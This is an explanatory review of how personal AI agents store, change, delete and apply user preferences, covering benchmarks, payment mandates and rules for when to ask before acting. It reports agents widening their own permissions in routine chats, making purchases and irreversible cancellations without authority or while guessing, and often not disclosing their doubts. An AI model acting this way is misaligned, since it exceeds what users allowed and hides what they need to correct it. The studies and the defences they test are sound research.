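Zhou and colleagues mostly tested rule changes in isolated trials, not over long periods in which users repeatedly change their minds. This gap matters because TellOnce removes a rule only when the user explicitly withdraws it. If a traveller slowly came to prefer the aisle again but never said so, the agent would keep enforcing the window rule, and more reliably than before.

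### When a preference turns into a permission

Better rule-following therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. Ding and colleagues point out that tests of personalisation usually reward an agent for following a preference more closely. They call the risk of following one too closely *over-adherence*, which is much the same as over-application. They know of no preference test that rewards an agent for correctly declining to use a preference.

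Ding and colleagues give the example of a user who likes fast checkout. The user may want the agent to fill in the address and card details without asking each time. Over many purchases, the stored preference can gradually turn into permission to skip the confirmation before paying. No single step looks alarming, but the user never agreed to the result. Ding and colleagues propose two rules to prevent this. A change to the memory may narrow a preference's scope or leave it alone, but must never widen it silently, and a permission that has lapsed must not come back by itself.

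The ban on silent widening suits permissions better than preferences. An agent that learns from experience will sometimes have good reason to widen a preference, for example after the traveller has chosen the aisle on several night flights as well. Wrongly widening a seat preference does little harm, but an agent should widen its permission to spend money only with the user's explicit agreement.

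Experiments show that permissions can widen in ordinary use. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns with OpenClaw, using four language models and no attacks. They then scored the changes the agent had made to its long-term files for weaker confirmation requirements, broader tool use and more unchecked independence.

Routine conversations produced risky file changes with all four models. With GPT-5.4, the average harm score was 5.5, within the range of 5.0 to 6.0 for conversations in which the researchers planted a malicious instruction. The agents often turned a request that made sense in one situation into a permanent default. A language model wrote the conversations, but tests that started from real users' interactions found the same risk. The score measures the file changes, not any harmful actions that followed.

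Xu and colleagues' remedy, StateGuard, has another model review every change to the files after a conversation and undo the dangerous ones. It brought the harm score close to zero, but it also undid many harmless changes. Losing a harmless change to a permission rule is acceptable, since the user only has to answer another confirmation, but losing an ordinary preference would mean the user has to teach it to the agent again. A designer might therefore apply the strict review only to changes that affect what the agent may do.

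The sample record has a separate field for permission for the same reason. An agent that knows the traveller likes windows can use that preference to choose a free seat, but it has no authority to pay $40 for a window seat. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) found that current models often commit to purchases beyond the point where people would want them to stop, and concludes that matching the user's tastes is not enough to make a purchase safe.

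### Permissions with an end date

Payment systems for agents go further and put permission to spend in a separate, signed document. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, calls this document a *mandate*. In the protocol's original version, a user who is present at the purchase signs a cart mandate for an exact basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, without them, signs an intent mandate. It describes what the agent may buy, can limit the purchase to certain merchants or refundable items, and includes an expiry time.

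Preferences should last longer than permissions to spend money. Suppose the traveller signs a mandate on Monday for the agent to buy a ticket to Denver if the fare drops below $250 by Friday. If the fare doesn't drop until Saturday, the agent still has the traveller's preferred airline and seat on record, but it has to ask before paying because its permission has expired. An agent that lost the seat preference every Friday would be of little use, but if the permission to spend $250 never expired, it could lead to an unwanted purchase months later, after the traveller had forgotten about it.

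A mandate should limit the number or total cost of purchases as well as set an expiry time, because a fast agent could make many purchases before the deadline. Ding and colleagues describe research that limits unauthorised actions by count instead of by time, so that the protection doesn't depend on how quickly the agent works. They also describe a method that rechecks the conditions just before the agent acts and stops the action if they have changed. This would prevent an agent from paying $290 for a fare that the user approved at $240.

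### What users can see, change and delete

Users have fewer tools for managing their preferences than the research designs would allow. The makers of personal agents offer several kinds of controls, which are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots begin with what ChatGPT already remembers and then learn how the user likes to work. Users can pause a dot at any time. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that they can set Custom Rules for what a dot does, and that a separate check takes place before it acts. These controls, like Muse's setting for how proactive it should be, govern what the agent does. Pausing a dot or making Muse less proactive stops unwanted bookings for a while, but if a traveller now prefers window seats, the stored preference still needs to change.

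ChatGPT's memory summary allows that more directly. According to OpenAI's help pages, users can type a correction or highlight a passage and correct it. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but leaves the original source in place. A stronger option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information in the summary and switches memory off, but doesn't delete past chats. The summary may omit details that ChatGPT can draw on, so ChatGPT may still have a seat preference that doesn't appear there.

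After a user deletes a conversation, the memory summary ChatGPT built from it can remain for another 30 days, according to OpenAI's help pages, cited in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). A traveller who wants to erase a preference therefore has to deal with both the memory and the chats behind it, and perhaps also with old airline emails in a connected account. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of a personalised answer below it, which can help the traveller find where the preference came from.

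Google has added a similar overview to the Gemini app. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes a memory summary that shows in one window what Gemini knows about the user and makes it easier to have the chatbot forget particular details. The guide is about the chatbot, and correcting the summary helps with Spark bookings only to the extent that Spark relies on the same memory.

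OpenClaw gives users the most direct access, because they can open USER.md, find "prefers aisle seats" and change it. But the same preference may also be in MEMORY.md or in a dated note, and OpenClaw's background process could copy it from the note back into the long-term file. Users have to know that these files exist and search them all.

These are all cases of a general problem, which is that copies of a deleted fact can survive elsewhere. Ding and colleagues list several such places, including raw logs, summaries, saved prompts, search indexes and procedures the agent has learned. Some systems reduce the weight of old memories, but this doesn't count as deletion because the system can still retrieve them when asked the right question. Only 66 of the 435 works in the survey deal with forgetting, compared with 269 on retrieval.

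One remedy in the survey is to record which sources each memory came from. When the user deletes a source, the system withdraws everything based on it and restores only what other evidence supports. If the traveller deletes a chat about aisle seats, for example, the seat preference would disappear unless other bookings also support it. This works only if the system has kept the links between memories and sources, so it fails for summaries that no longer record their sources.

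Even complete deletion removes a preference only from the agent's own memory. It doesn't cancel a ticket or reset the seat preference in the traveller's airline account. The agent also needs a list of the changes it has made elsewhere, so that it can offer to reverse them when the user cancels the preference that led to them.

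## How well do current agents follow preferences that change or depend on context?

A well-designed record helps only if the agent finds the right preference when needed, recognizes whether it applies, and acts on it. The agents that researchers tested in 2026 often failed at all three, and a memory that helped with one step could make the agent worse at another.

### Four months with four simulated users

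*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a test of interaction preferences that measures whether an agent can learn how someone wants it to behave, keep that person's work and private life apart, and notice when their wishes change.

The researchers modelled four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, because the shows' transcripts reveal in detail how the characters like others to treat them. They changed names and places to keep models from recognising the characters. Each user has 14 interaction preferences, such as how long replies should be, how much of its reasoning the agent should show, and whether it may get in touch unprompted. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal matters, for a total of 28 settings per user. The work and personal settings differ for 18 of the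 56 preferences across the four users.

Each user's story runs for 99 sessions over four fictional months. In 94 of them, the agent carries out a task and the user reacts to how the agent does it. The user may object to an unwanted reminder, for example, but never names the setting they would prefer. In the other five, something the agent does turns out badly and the user changes one setting. A user whose agent sent a message too early might want to approve similar messages from then on.

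At the end, the researchers tested every setting in a short new session where the agent had to choose from a list. They also tested the five changing settings just before each change. The agent had no transcript of earlier sessions, so it had to rely on its memory for what the user wanted.

They tried four memory systems with each of four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With *file memory*, a language model condenses older conversations into one text file, and the agent reads the whole file every time. The other systems use *retrieval*, searching a store of messages or notes for the entries most similar to the user's latest message. The table shows averages over the four models.

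| What the agent had | Right setting at the end | Right both before and after a change | Right both at work and in private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| Retrieval of past messages | 49.9% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Retrieval with Mem0 | 50.0% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| Retrieval with MemOS | 50.0% | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| The correct setting, supplied by the researchers | About 99% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

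Picking settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time. Four months of experience therefore added almost nothing for agents with retrieval and about ten percentage points (95% interval: 4 to 16) for agents with file memory.

The tasks in the last two columns are harder because the agent has to be right on two occasions that call for different answers. Two independent guesses, each with a 45% chance of being right, would both be right about 20% of the time. No memory system clearly beat that rate at separating work from private life.

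The evidence that file memory helps agents track changes is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at separating contexts. With file memory, agents got an average of about five of the 20 changed settings right both before and after the change, compared with about two without memory, and every model improved. The drop in the last column, from about four of 18 preferences to between two and three, comes almost entirely from GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen. With so few cases, it is safer to conclude that file memory didn't help agents separate contexts than that it made them worse at it.

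Real users would give an agent less feedback than the simulated users did, but some of it would be more direct. Two people checked a sample of the simulated reactions and found that 99.3% conveyed the intended preference, whereas many real users say nothing when an agent annoys them. But a real user could also say "stop explaining everything", which the rules of the test didn't allow.

### Why memory helped so little

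Li, Chen and colleagues examined the information agents had when they made their choices. An applicable interaction preference appeared in only 7 of 334 sampled cases with retrieval, compared with 60 of 111 with file memory.

The retrieval systems could save a preference and still fail to retrieve it when it applied. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted, and all the systems had stored the objection. When a similar decision came up, simple retrieval returned the reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other details of past tasks. All three agents wrongly chose to contact the user often. The agent with file memory saw the objection and chose correctly.

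A search by resemblance can miss a preference that doesn't share a subject with the request. A message about a quarterly report resembles earlier messages about quarterly reports, but it doesn't much resemble "please don't chase me about these things". Li, Chen and colleagues note that similar memory systems answered most questions correctly in an earlier test of content preferences, where the request and the preference are more likely to share a subject.

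File memory has a different weakness. The agent always sees the whole file, but condensing conversations into it can lose the context a preference applies to. In a personal session, one user asked the agent to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and a later correction from a work session as a narrow exception. At work the user wanted the agent to organise several topics together, but three of the four models still took them one at a time in every run. When a user's preferences differed between two contexts, agents with file memory applied the preference from the other context in 26.9% of cases.

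When memory doesn't supply a clear answer, the model makes its usual choice. Most wrong choices on changed or context-dependent settings matched what the same model chose with no memory.

### The dessert order and the missing rule

Retrieval can miss content preferences too. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences about food, shopping, leisure and travel. An agent handles a series of orders and bookings for each user. Between tasks it receives new conversations and activity logs, in which a preference may appear, disappear or change. One user goes from liking fruit tea in general to liking only watermelon flavour, switches from sea-view hotel rooms to executive floors, and stops liking sushi. About a fifth of the activity is misleading, such as an order placed for somebody else.

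The researchers ran each task four times, giving the agent either the user's whole history, a summary that a language model kept rewriting, or retrieval. The table shows the average success rate for four of the stronger models.

| Model | Whole history | Rewritten summary | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4% | 42.8% | 33.9% |
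| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2% | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the test, succeeded in all four runs on only 34% of tasks, even with the whole history. These scores cover complete tasks, so they include mistakes in using the ordering tools and don't isolate how well agents follow changed preferences. But Chen and colleagues found that most failures by two DeepSeek models came from missing or ignoring a preference. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items instead of what the user liked.

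In one task, a user asks for a bowl of room-temperature Cantonese sweet soup, delivered to her home. She doesn't mention that she loves durian, or that she wants deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3. A shop rated 5.0 charges 26 yuan for durian soup, and one rated 4.0 charges 24 yuan for the same soup.

The agent with the whole history and the agent with the rewritten summary both ordered from the better shop. The agent with retrieval found records about durian but not the rule about ratings, so it ordered from the cheaper shop without checking. It failed the task despite meeting six of the seven requirements.

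The rule about ratings was easy to miss because it applied to every delivery, so it didn't resemble this particular request. Likewise, an agent that searches its memory for "Denver" could miss a traveller's spending limit for extras. One remedy is to keep a short list of broad rules that the agent always reads and use search only for details.

The same user also shows how retrieval can bring back an old preference. In the fictional timeline, she gave up spicy food for light Cantonese dishes in March, but in June retrieval still returned her spicy orders from the year before. After she stopped eating pork, it returned old pork orders. The rewritten summary recorded both changes. Over her 20 tasks, the summary's average score was 0.18 higher than retrieval's on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 56 users, however, the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.02.

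### Counting outdated answers as mistakes

A test can hide the return of old preferences if it checks only whether an answer contains the right information. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, subtract points for outdated information as well. Their score for an answer is

*P* − λ(1 − *F*), with a minimum of zero,

where *P* is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the proportion of checks that concern outdated facts. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one that no longer holds. If it includes all four, *P* is 1, *F* is 0 and λ is 0.25, so the score is 0.75 instead of 1.

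In a test of four models and six memory systems on simulated conversations lasting up to three months, the models often reused information that the user had changed or withdrawn, and the memory systems improved results only marginally. The test's scoring may be too lenient for agents that act, because a written answer that mentions both the old and the new preference is partly useful, but an agent making a booking has to choose one seat.

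A last-write-wins memory keeps only the newest preference, so it can erase a rule that still holds in some situations. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state collapse" and proposes storing a history of changes, with the evidence for each, alongside the current memory. Agents averaged 39.6% on tasks involving changing software and changing user preferences, and adding the history improved accuracy by only 1.5% on average. It helped more with questions about how a user's preferences had developed over time, which is information an agent would need to notice that a traveller keeps going back to aisle seats.

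### Knowing a preference without acting on it

Agents don't always act on a user's preference, even when they have it. In MemPABench, agents given the correct setting chose it about 99% of the time, so they understood the options. A language model then rated how well the agent's behaviour matched the setting, from 1 to 5.

Agents had the most trouble with five settings. Three required agents to hold back, by hiding their reasoning, keeping replies terse or offering few alternatives. One agent, for example, chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". The other two settings concerned how agents should gather missing information, and agents mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions. When agents had correctly chosen one of these five settings, their behaviour scored at least 4 in only 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the other 25 settings.

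In these five settings, supplying the right answer raised correct choices from 33% to 96%, but raised good behaviour only from 24% to 59%. Better memory alone wouldn't close that gap. Checking the finished work against a rule, as TellOnce does, might help, since word limits and forbidden sections are easy to check.

VitaBench's results are similar for content preferences. Even when Chen and colleagues gave models the user's true preferences for each task, the Claude models scored 51.2 out of 100 and the DeepSeek models 52.7, failing almost half the tasks.

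*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measured the gap between remembering a preference and acting on it by testing each of 1,000 preferences in two ways. One test asked about the preference, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other made a request that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

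The form in which an agent receives a preference seems to matter. Given the full conversation history, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% of the preferences it remembered. It acted on 55% when the memory system Mem0 had first reduced the history to short facts. The researchers tested all the memory systems with this old, small model, so newer models may gain less. Systems were worst at acting on preferences related to health and therapy, where mistakes can do the most harm.

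### Preferences applied where they do not belong

An agent can also apply a preference where it doesn't fit. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models the stored profile of a user with preferences such as jokes, emojis and bold headings. The models then had to write formal letters and messages on the user's behalf to recipients such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Bold headings might suit a letter to a tax official, but jokes would not.

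The test has ten user profiles with five preferences each, and 39 combinations of recipient and task. The researchers kept only cases in which three annotators agreed on whether a preference was appropriate. They measured separately how often each model applied appropriate and inappropriate preferences. The last column shows how often the model applied inappropriate preferences after the researchers told it to use only those that suited the task.

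| Model | Applied when appropriate | Applied when inappropriate | Inappropriate use after the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 38% | Not tested |

Gemini 3 Pro followed preferences most often and also misapplied them most often, while Mistral 7B did both least often. Yoon and colleagues see this as a general pattern, in which models personalise more or less without becoming more selective about when to do so. Allowing a model to reason before answering also raised both rates.

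This pattern doesn't always hold, though. The first four models in the table applied almost the same share of appropriate preferences, yet their misuse rates ranged from 41% to 86%. The instruction cut Gemini's misuse by almost 74 points and its appropriate use by only four. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in how models treat stored preferences by default, which developers can change. Even so, every model still misused some preferences.

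Every model could list all the preferences when asked, so memory wasn't the cause. The language model that judged the letters agreed with human readers on about 89% of a sample, which is accurate enough for differences this large. However, the cases were all formal and clear-cut. A message to a colleague who is also a friend would be harder for both people and models to judge.

Personal preferences can also distort an assistant's answers to its own user. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. A memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

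Researchers showed people and models a request with one stored preference, and asked them whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it decide the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. DeepSeek V3 was correct 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the researchers had instructed the models to consider whether the preference applied.

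Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their figures only partly support this, since the smallest model scored lowest in this test. Their explanation for the errors is plausible. They describe an "attraction bias", in which words already in the model's context become more likely to appear in its answer. For example, when a user who liked lively reunions asked for a gift for a cat, the stored preference shifted the answer towards parties.

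Their remedy is to consider how the user would have worded the request if the preference mattered. They express this with Bayes' rule:

P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*)

Here *i* is what the user might mean, *q* is the request and *m* is the stored memory. Someone who wanted their favourite fast music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the method gives that reading a low probability even though the memory supports it. The method fixed about 80% of a set of errors from a commercial assistant. Because the set contained only errors, this result doesn't show how often the method would spoil a correct answer. In the researchers' own test, it led the models to ignore a relevant preference slightly more often.

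Models ignore an allergy when planning a picnic but put jokes in a letter to a loan officer. This may be because "use a humorous tone" works like an instruction, which a model can follow in any text, while a model recognizes that the allergy matters only if it thinks through what a picnic involves. If so, telling an agent to make more use of its memory could reduce the first error and increase the second.

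### When personal traits affect professional tasks

Over-application has more serious consequences when the agent acts. An agent usually acts by calling a *tool*, a piece of software with settings that the agent fills in and the user seldom sees. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied whether memories of a user's private life can change those settings.

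The MemDrift test has 105 scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each pairs a professional task with memories that reveal a personal trait, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, it checks the data quickly, even though the task calls for a thorough check.

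The researchers measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memories. This share was 38% to 83% across eight models when the agent had memories of a trait, and 5% to 12% when its memories were equally personal but neutral.

Those figures describe selected worst cases. A language model wrote each scenario, tested it on GPT-5.2 and revised it over several attempts to produce as much harm as possible. The rates therefore show how badly the models can go wrong. Dabas and colleagues say the rates don't show how often this happens to real users.

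Some of the effect also came from words that appeared in both the memories and the tool's settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped the memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41% for GPT-5.4. An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 10% as similarly vulnerable. The researchers caused harmful changes in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

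The effect persisted with three common memory systems. These often removed the context in which a preference arose, so a remark about novels reached the agent as a general liking for speed. Even with the full context, a model may treat a trait as an instruction. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or careless. When the researchers shifted the activity back, the correct setting returned in 49 of 66 cases.

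Simple defences helped only partly. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced harmful changes from 50% to 33%. A separate filter removed every harmful memory from the MemDrift scenarios, where personal and professional matters are unrelated. On 50 mixed cases, however, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. For example, it might discard the fact that a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer, even though that suggests a vegetarian menu.

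This matters more for the ticket's conditions than for the choice of seat. A traveller who likes a bargain may be happy with the cheapest fare for a weekend away, but would not want the agent to book a nonrefundable ticket for a client meeting that might be rescheduled.

### Results on newer models

The studies of over-application mostly tested models from 2025 and early 2026. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The agents received 3,051 past events from the life of one fictional user and could also ask that user questions.

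Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got every detail right in only 47.7% of tasks. It chose correctly on 76.3% of the details it could have worked out from the history. The rest of the shortfall came mainly from details only the user could supply. These agents now operate apps well, so their remaining errors are largely about what the particular user wants.

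Ten of the tasks test preference drift. In one, which is close to the flight example, most of the user's past flights were in window seats, but in recent months they have always chosen the aisle. In another 11 tasks, the user's request contradicts a habit, as when someone who normally takes cheap rides asks for a premium car for a special trip. In both groups, agents scored below their average on the user's preferences but completed the actions as reliably as in other tasks. Each task changes its group's success rate by nine or ten points, so the comparison shows where agents have difficulty but not how much.

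Newer models may also be inconsistent. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about 100 fictional people whose circumstances changed over time, repeating each question three times. Cheaper models, of the kind a personal agent might use, scored below 60% at working out someone's current situation and answered fewer than 6% of those questions fully correctly in all three runs. A stronger model scored 75.5% across all types of question but was fully correct all three times on only 34.7%. When models got someone's current situation wrong, they had usually left out a necessary fact, even though they had often found relevant evidence. An agent with this problem might book a traveller the right seat in March and the wrong one in April, even though the traveller hadn't changed anything.

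Most of these tests also give the agent a finished history. *AdaptArena* (2026), a test for agents that use websites, uses recorded histories because long live trials are expensive and hard to repeat. But an agent that reads someone else's record can't be misled by its own earlier choices. MemPABench is closer to real use because each agent learns from reactions to its own actions.

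## When should an agent ask, and when should it act?

An agent could avoid many of these mistakes by asking the user. But every question takes the user's time, and an agent that checks each detail hands back much of the work it was supposed to take over. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied when software should interrupt its user.

### From confidence to cost

*Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Maes, 1994) described agents that learned to handle email and schedule meetings by watching their users. For each prediction, the agent calculated its confidence and compared it with two thresholds that the user had set. If its confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action and waited for approval. If it passed the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and kept a record that the user could check. With thresholds of 60% and 90%, an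 agent that was 73% sure the user wanted a window seat would suggest one but wouldn't book it.

An agent deciding whether to ask should consider how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how confident it is. Being 90% sure is plenty for choosing a free seat but probably too little for buying a nonrefundable ticket. Users could set a confidence threshold for each kind of action, but they would have to guess a sensible number for every one.

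Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived the thresholds from costs and benefits instead. The test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and decided whether to help schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. The expected value of acting was then

*p* × (value of acting if the user wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if they don't)

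and LookOut compared it with the expected value of doing nothing. As Knowt's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a set of study notes on the paper, explains, adding a question as a third option produces two thresholds again. One separates doing nothing from asking, and the other separates asking from acting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that adding a meeting to the calendar takes the user 5 minutes, sorting out an unwanted invitation takes 20, and answering a question takes 1. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the meeting. If the agent does nothing, the user loses 5*p* minutes on average. If it sends the invitation, the user loses 20(1 − *p*) minutes on average. If it asks, the user loses 1 minute either way. Asking is therefore better than doing nothing when *p* is above 20%, and sending the invitation is better than asking when *p* is above 95%.

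The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. If they are concentrating on something else and would lose 4 minutes to a question, both thresholds move to 80%, so asking is never the best option. LookOut took account of the user's attention by waiting before it offered help with an email. It used the email's length to estimate how long the user would want to read first.

Horvitz also recommended that a system do less when it is less sure. If LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it could show the relevant week in the calendar instead of creating an appointment. A personal agent could likewise shortlist three flights instead of booking one.

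### What a wrong seat costs

Doing nothing isn't really an option when the agent books a flight, because the traveller has to sit somewhere. That leaves acting and asking, and the rule becomes:

act if (chance of being wrong) × (cost of being wrong) < (cost of a question)

Under the earlier assumptions about exceptions and lasting changes, a traveller who has asked for a window seat twice in a row has about a 73% chance of wanting one next time, so an agent that books one has about a 27% chance of being wrong. Suppose answering a question takes the traveller 1 minute. If they can change the seat in the airline's app in 3 minutes, booking without asking wastes an average of 0.27 × 3, or about 0.8 minutes. This is less than the time needed to answer a question, so the agent should book the window seat and tell the traveller it has done so. If the flight is nearly full and changing seats would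 take an hour on the phone, the expected loss is about 16 minutes, so the agent should ask.

The same rule shows how sure the agent has to be before acting, if a question costs 1 minute.

| Time it takes to fix a mistake | Confidence needed to act without asking |
| --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 98.3% |
| 8 hours | 99.8% |

After only one window request, the aisle is still the better guess, with a 26% chance of being wrong. The risk is almost the same after two requests, when the agent would book the window instead, so the case for asking is about equally strong.

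The calculation covers a single booking, so it understates the value of asking. The answer to "Do you want window seats from now on?" could improve every later booking too. Even with a clear answer, the agent would still be wrong on roughly one flight in ten under the earlier assumptions, because the traveller will sometimes make exceptions. If each mistake wastes 3 minutes, the answer reduces the expected loss from about 0.8 minutes per flight to 0.3, which makes up for the interruption after two flights. This assumes that the agent wouldn't have learned the answer anyway, which is reasonable for a traveller who seldom comments on their seat.

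Much of the burden of a question also comes from the interruption. If the agent already has to ask the traveller for permission to pay, it can add "window or aisle?" to the same message, which might take six seconds to answer. When a question is that quick, the agent should ask even if a mistake would take only 3 minutes to fix. But it has to present the seat as a choice, not as one detail of a booking to approve.

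Some mistakes are hard to measure in minutes. An agent can easily compare an hour on the phone with a one-minute question, but it can't easily put a time on an email that offends a friend, and people may resent an unauthorised purchase even if they get their money back. The rule is most useful where the agent can estimate how bad a mistake would be, as it often can for seats, fares and deliveries.

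### Reversibility and time to object

Before deciding whether to ask, an agent can also look for ways to make a mistake less harmful, such as choosing a refundable fare or telling the user about a choice while they can still change it.

Telling the user about an action helps only if they read the message in time. Suppose a traveller can fix a wrong booking in 3 minutes today, but fixing it later will take an hour. If there is a 90% chance that they notice the agent's message today, a mistake takes an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 minutes to fix. An agent with a 5% chance of being wrong should then book and tell the traveller, because the expected loss is only about 0.4 minutes. Without the message, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, and the agent should ask before booking.

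For the traveller who corrects only one unwanted seat in five, however, the average loss from a mistake is 48.6 minutes, so the expected loss is 2.4 minutes even with a 5% chance of error. A message is also not enough for the 27% risk in the seat example, where the expected loss is still 2.3 minutes with a traveller who notices 90% of the time. Giving the user a chance to object is therefore a good safeguard when the agent's choice is probably right, but asking is better when the agent is largely guessing.

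Sometimes the agent can save the user time by finding the answer itself. For example, it can check whether a fare is refundable or search old emails for the traveller's frequent-flyer number.

### A standard for looking, asking and telling

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, turn these options into a standard for when an agent may act. Every request takes some things for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits that name. Under the standard, published in November 2026, the agent may act only if each such claim meets one of three conditions:

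- *Settled:* what the agent has seen shows that the claim is true. For example, a complete search returns one reservation.
- *Resolved:* the agent has raised the doubt with the user, who has answered it or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- *Disclosed:* the agent tells the user about the doubt while they can still undo the action.

Unlike the cost rule, the standard doesn't depend on how likely or serious a mistake is. If there is a 1% chance that a second reservation exists, and cancelling the wrong one would waste an hour, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, so the cost rule would let the agent cancel without asking. Under Zhao and colleagues' standard, the agent would first have to look further or ask, unless the user could reverse the cancellation. This strictness suits facts better than preferences, because a search can establish how many reservations there are, but booking history can't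 fully establish what the traveller wants today.

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier models and three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) on 16 tasks of this kind. The agents could search for records, open them and take one irreversible action. The researchers varied what the search showed when two records matched. An agent that acted in those cases was guessing which one the user meant.

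| What the search returned | Earlier models acted | Newest models acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count showing two matches | 54% | 0% |
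| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The results in the second row come from a limit of the search tool, not of the models. If a search result looks the same whether one record matches or two, no agent can be more careful when there are two without also being more careful when there is one. Zhao and colleagues prove this for any agent that hasn't yet asked the user a question. Telling the agent to be careful will therefore produce unnecessary questions as well as useful ones, so a designer who wants fewer wrong cancellations has to improve the search tool.

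When asked, most of the earlier models could report that there were two matches, but most of the models that could do so still acted in at least a quarter of runs. The newest models opened the second record every time and never acted. More reasoning seems to help. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%. At high effort, it acted in fewer than 5% of the ambiguous cases and almost all of the clear ones.

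A user's claim can also prompt an agent to check. In another set of tasks, the user wanted to delete or deactivate something that was still in use. If the user said "it is empty" about a folder with a file in it, for example, models were more likely to notice the contradiction. The 27 earlier models that acted reliably when such claims were true went ahead in 28% of runs when the claim was false, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. But saying "there is only one" about a reservation raised wrongful action from 65% to 78% in a group of 18 models. The file count was attached to the record the agent was about to delete, whereas the other reservation was out of view.

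In practice, the models often didn't disclose their doubts, and an undo button is of little use to a traveller who doesn't know there is anything to undo. When the researchers gave 13 of the earlier models a way to undo the action, the more cautious ones acted more often. But of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of those runs.

A test based on customer service for a shop included a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that also checked the customer's street largely solved the problem. This added a question, but a truthful customer could answer it at once.

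### One user and several agents

An agent's question causes more delay when other agents are waiting for the same person. Someone planning a trip might have one agent booking flights, another comparing insurance and a third arranging a dinner. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation. Each agent is missing one piece of information. In each period it can search for the answer, do other work or wait, and it may also send the user a question. The user is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

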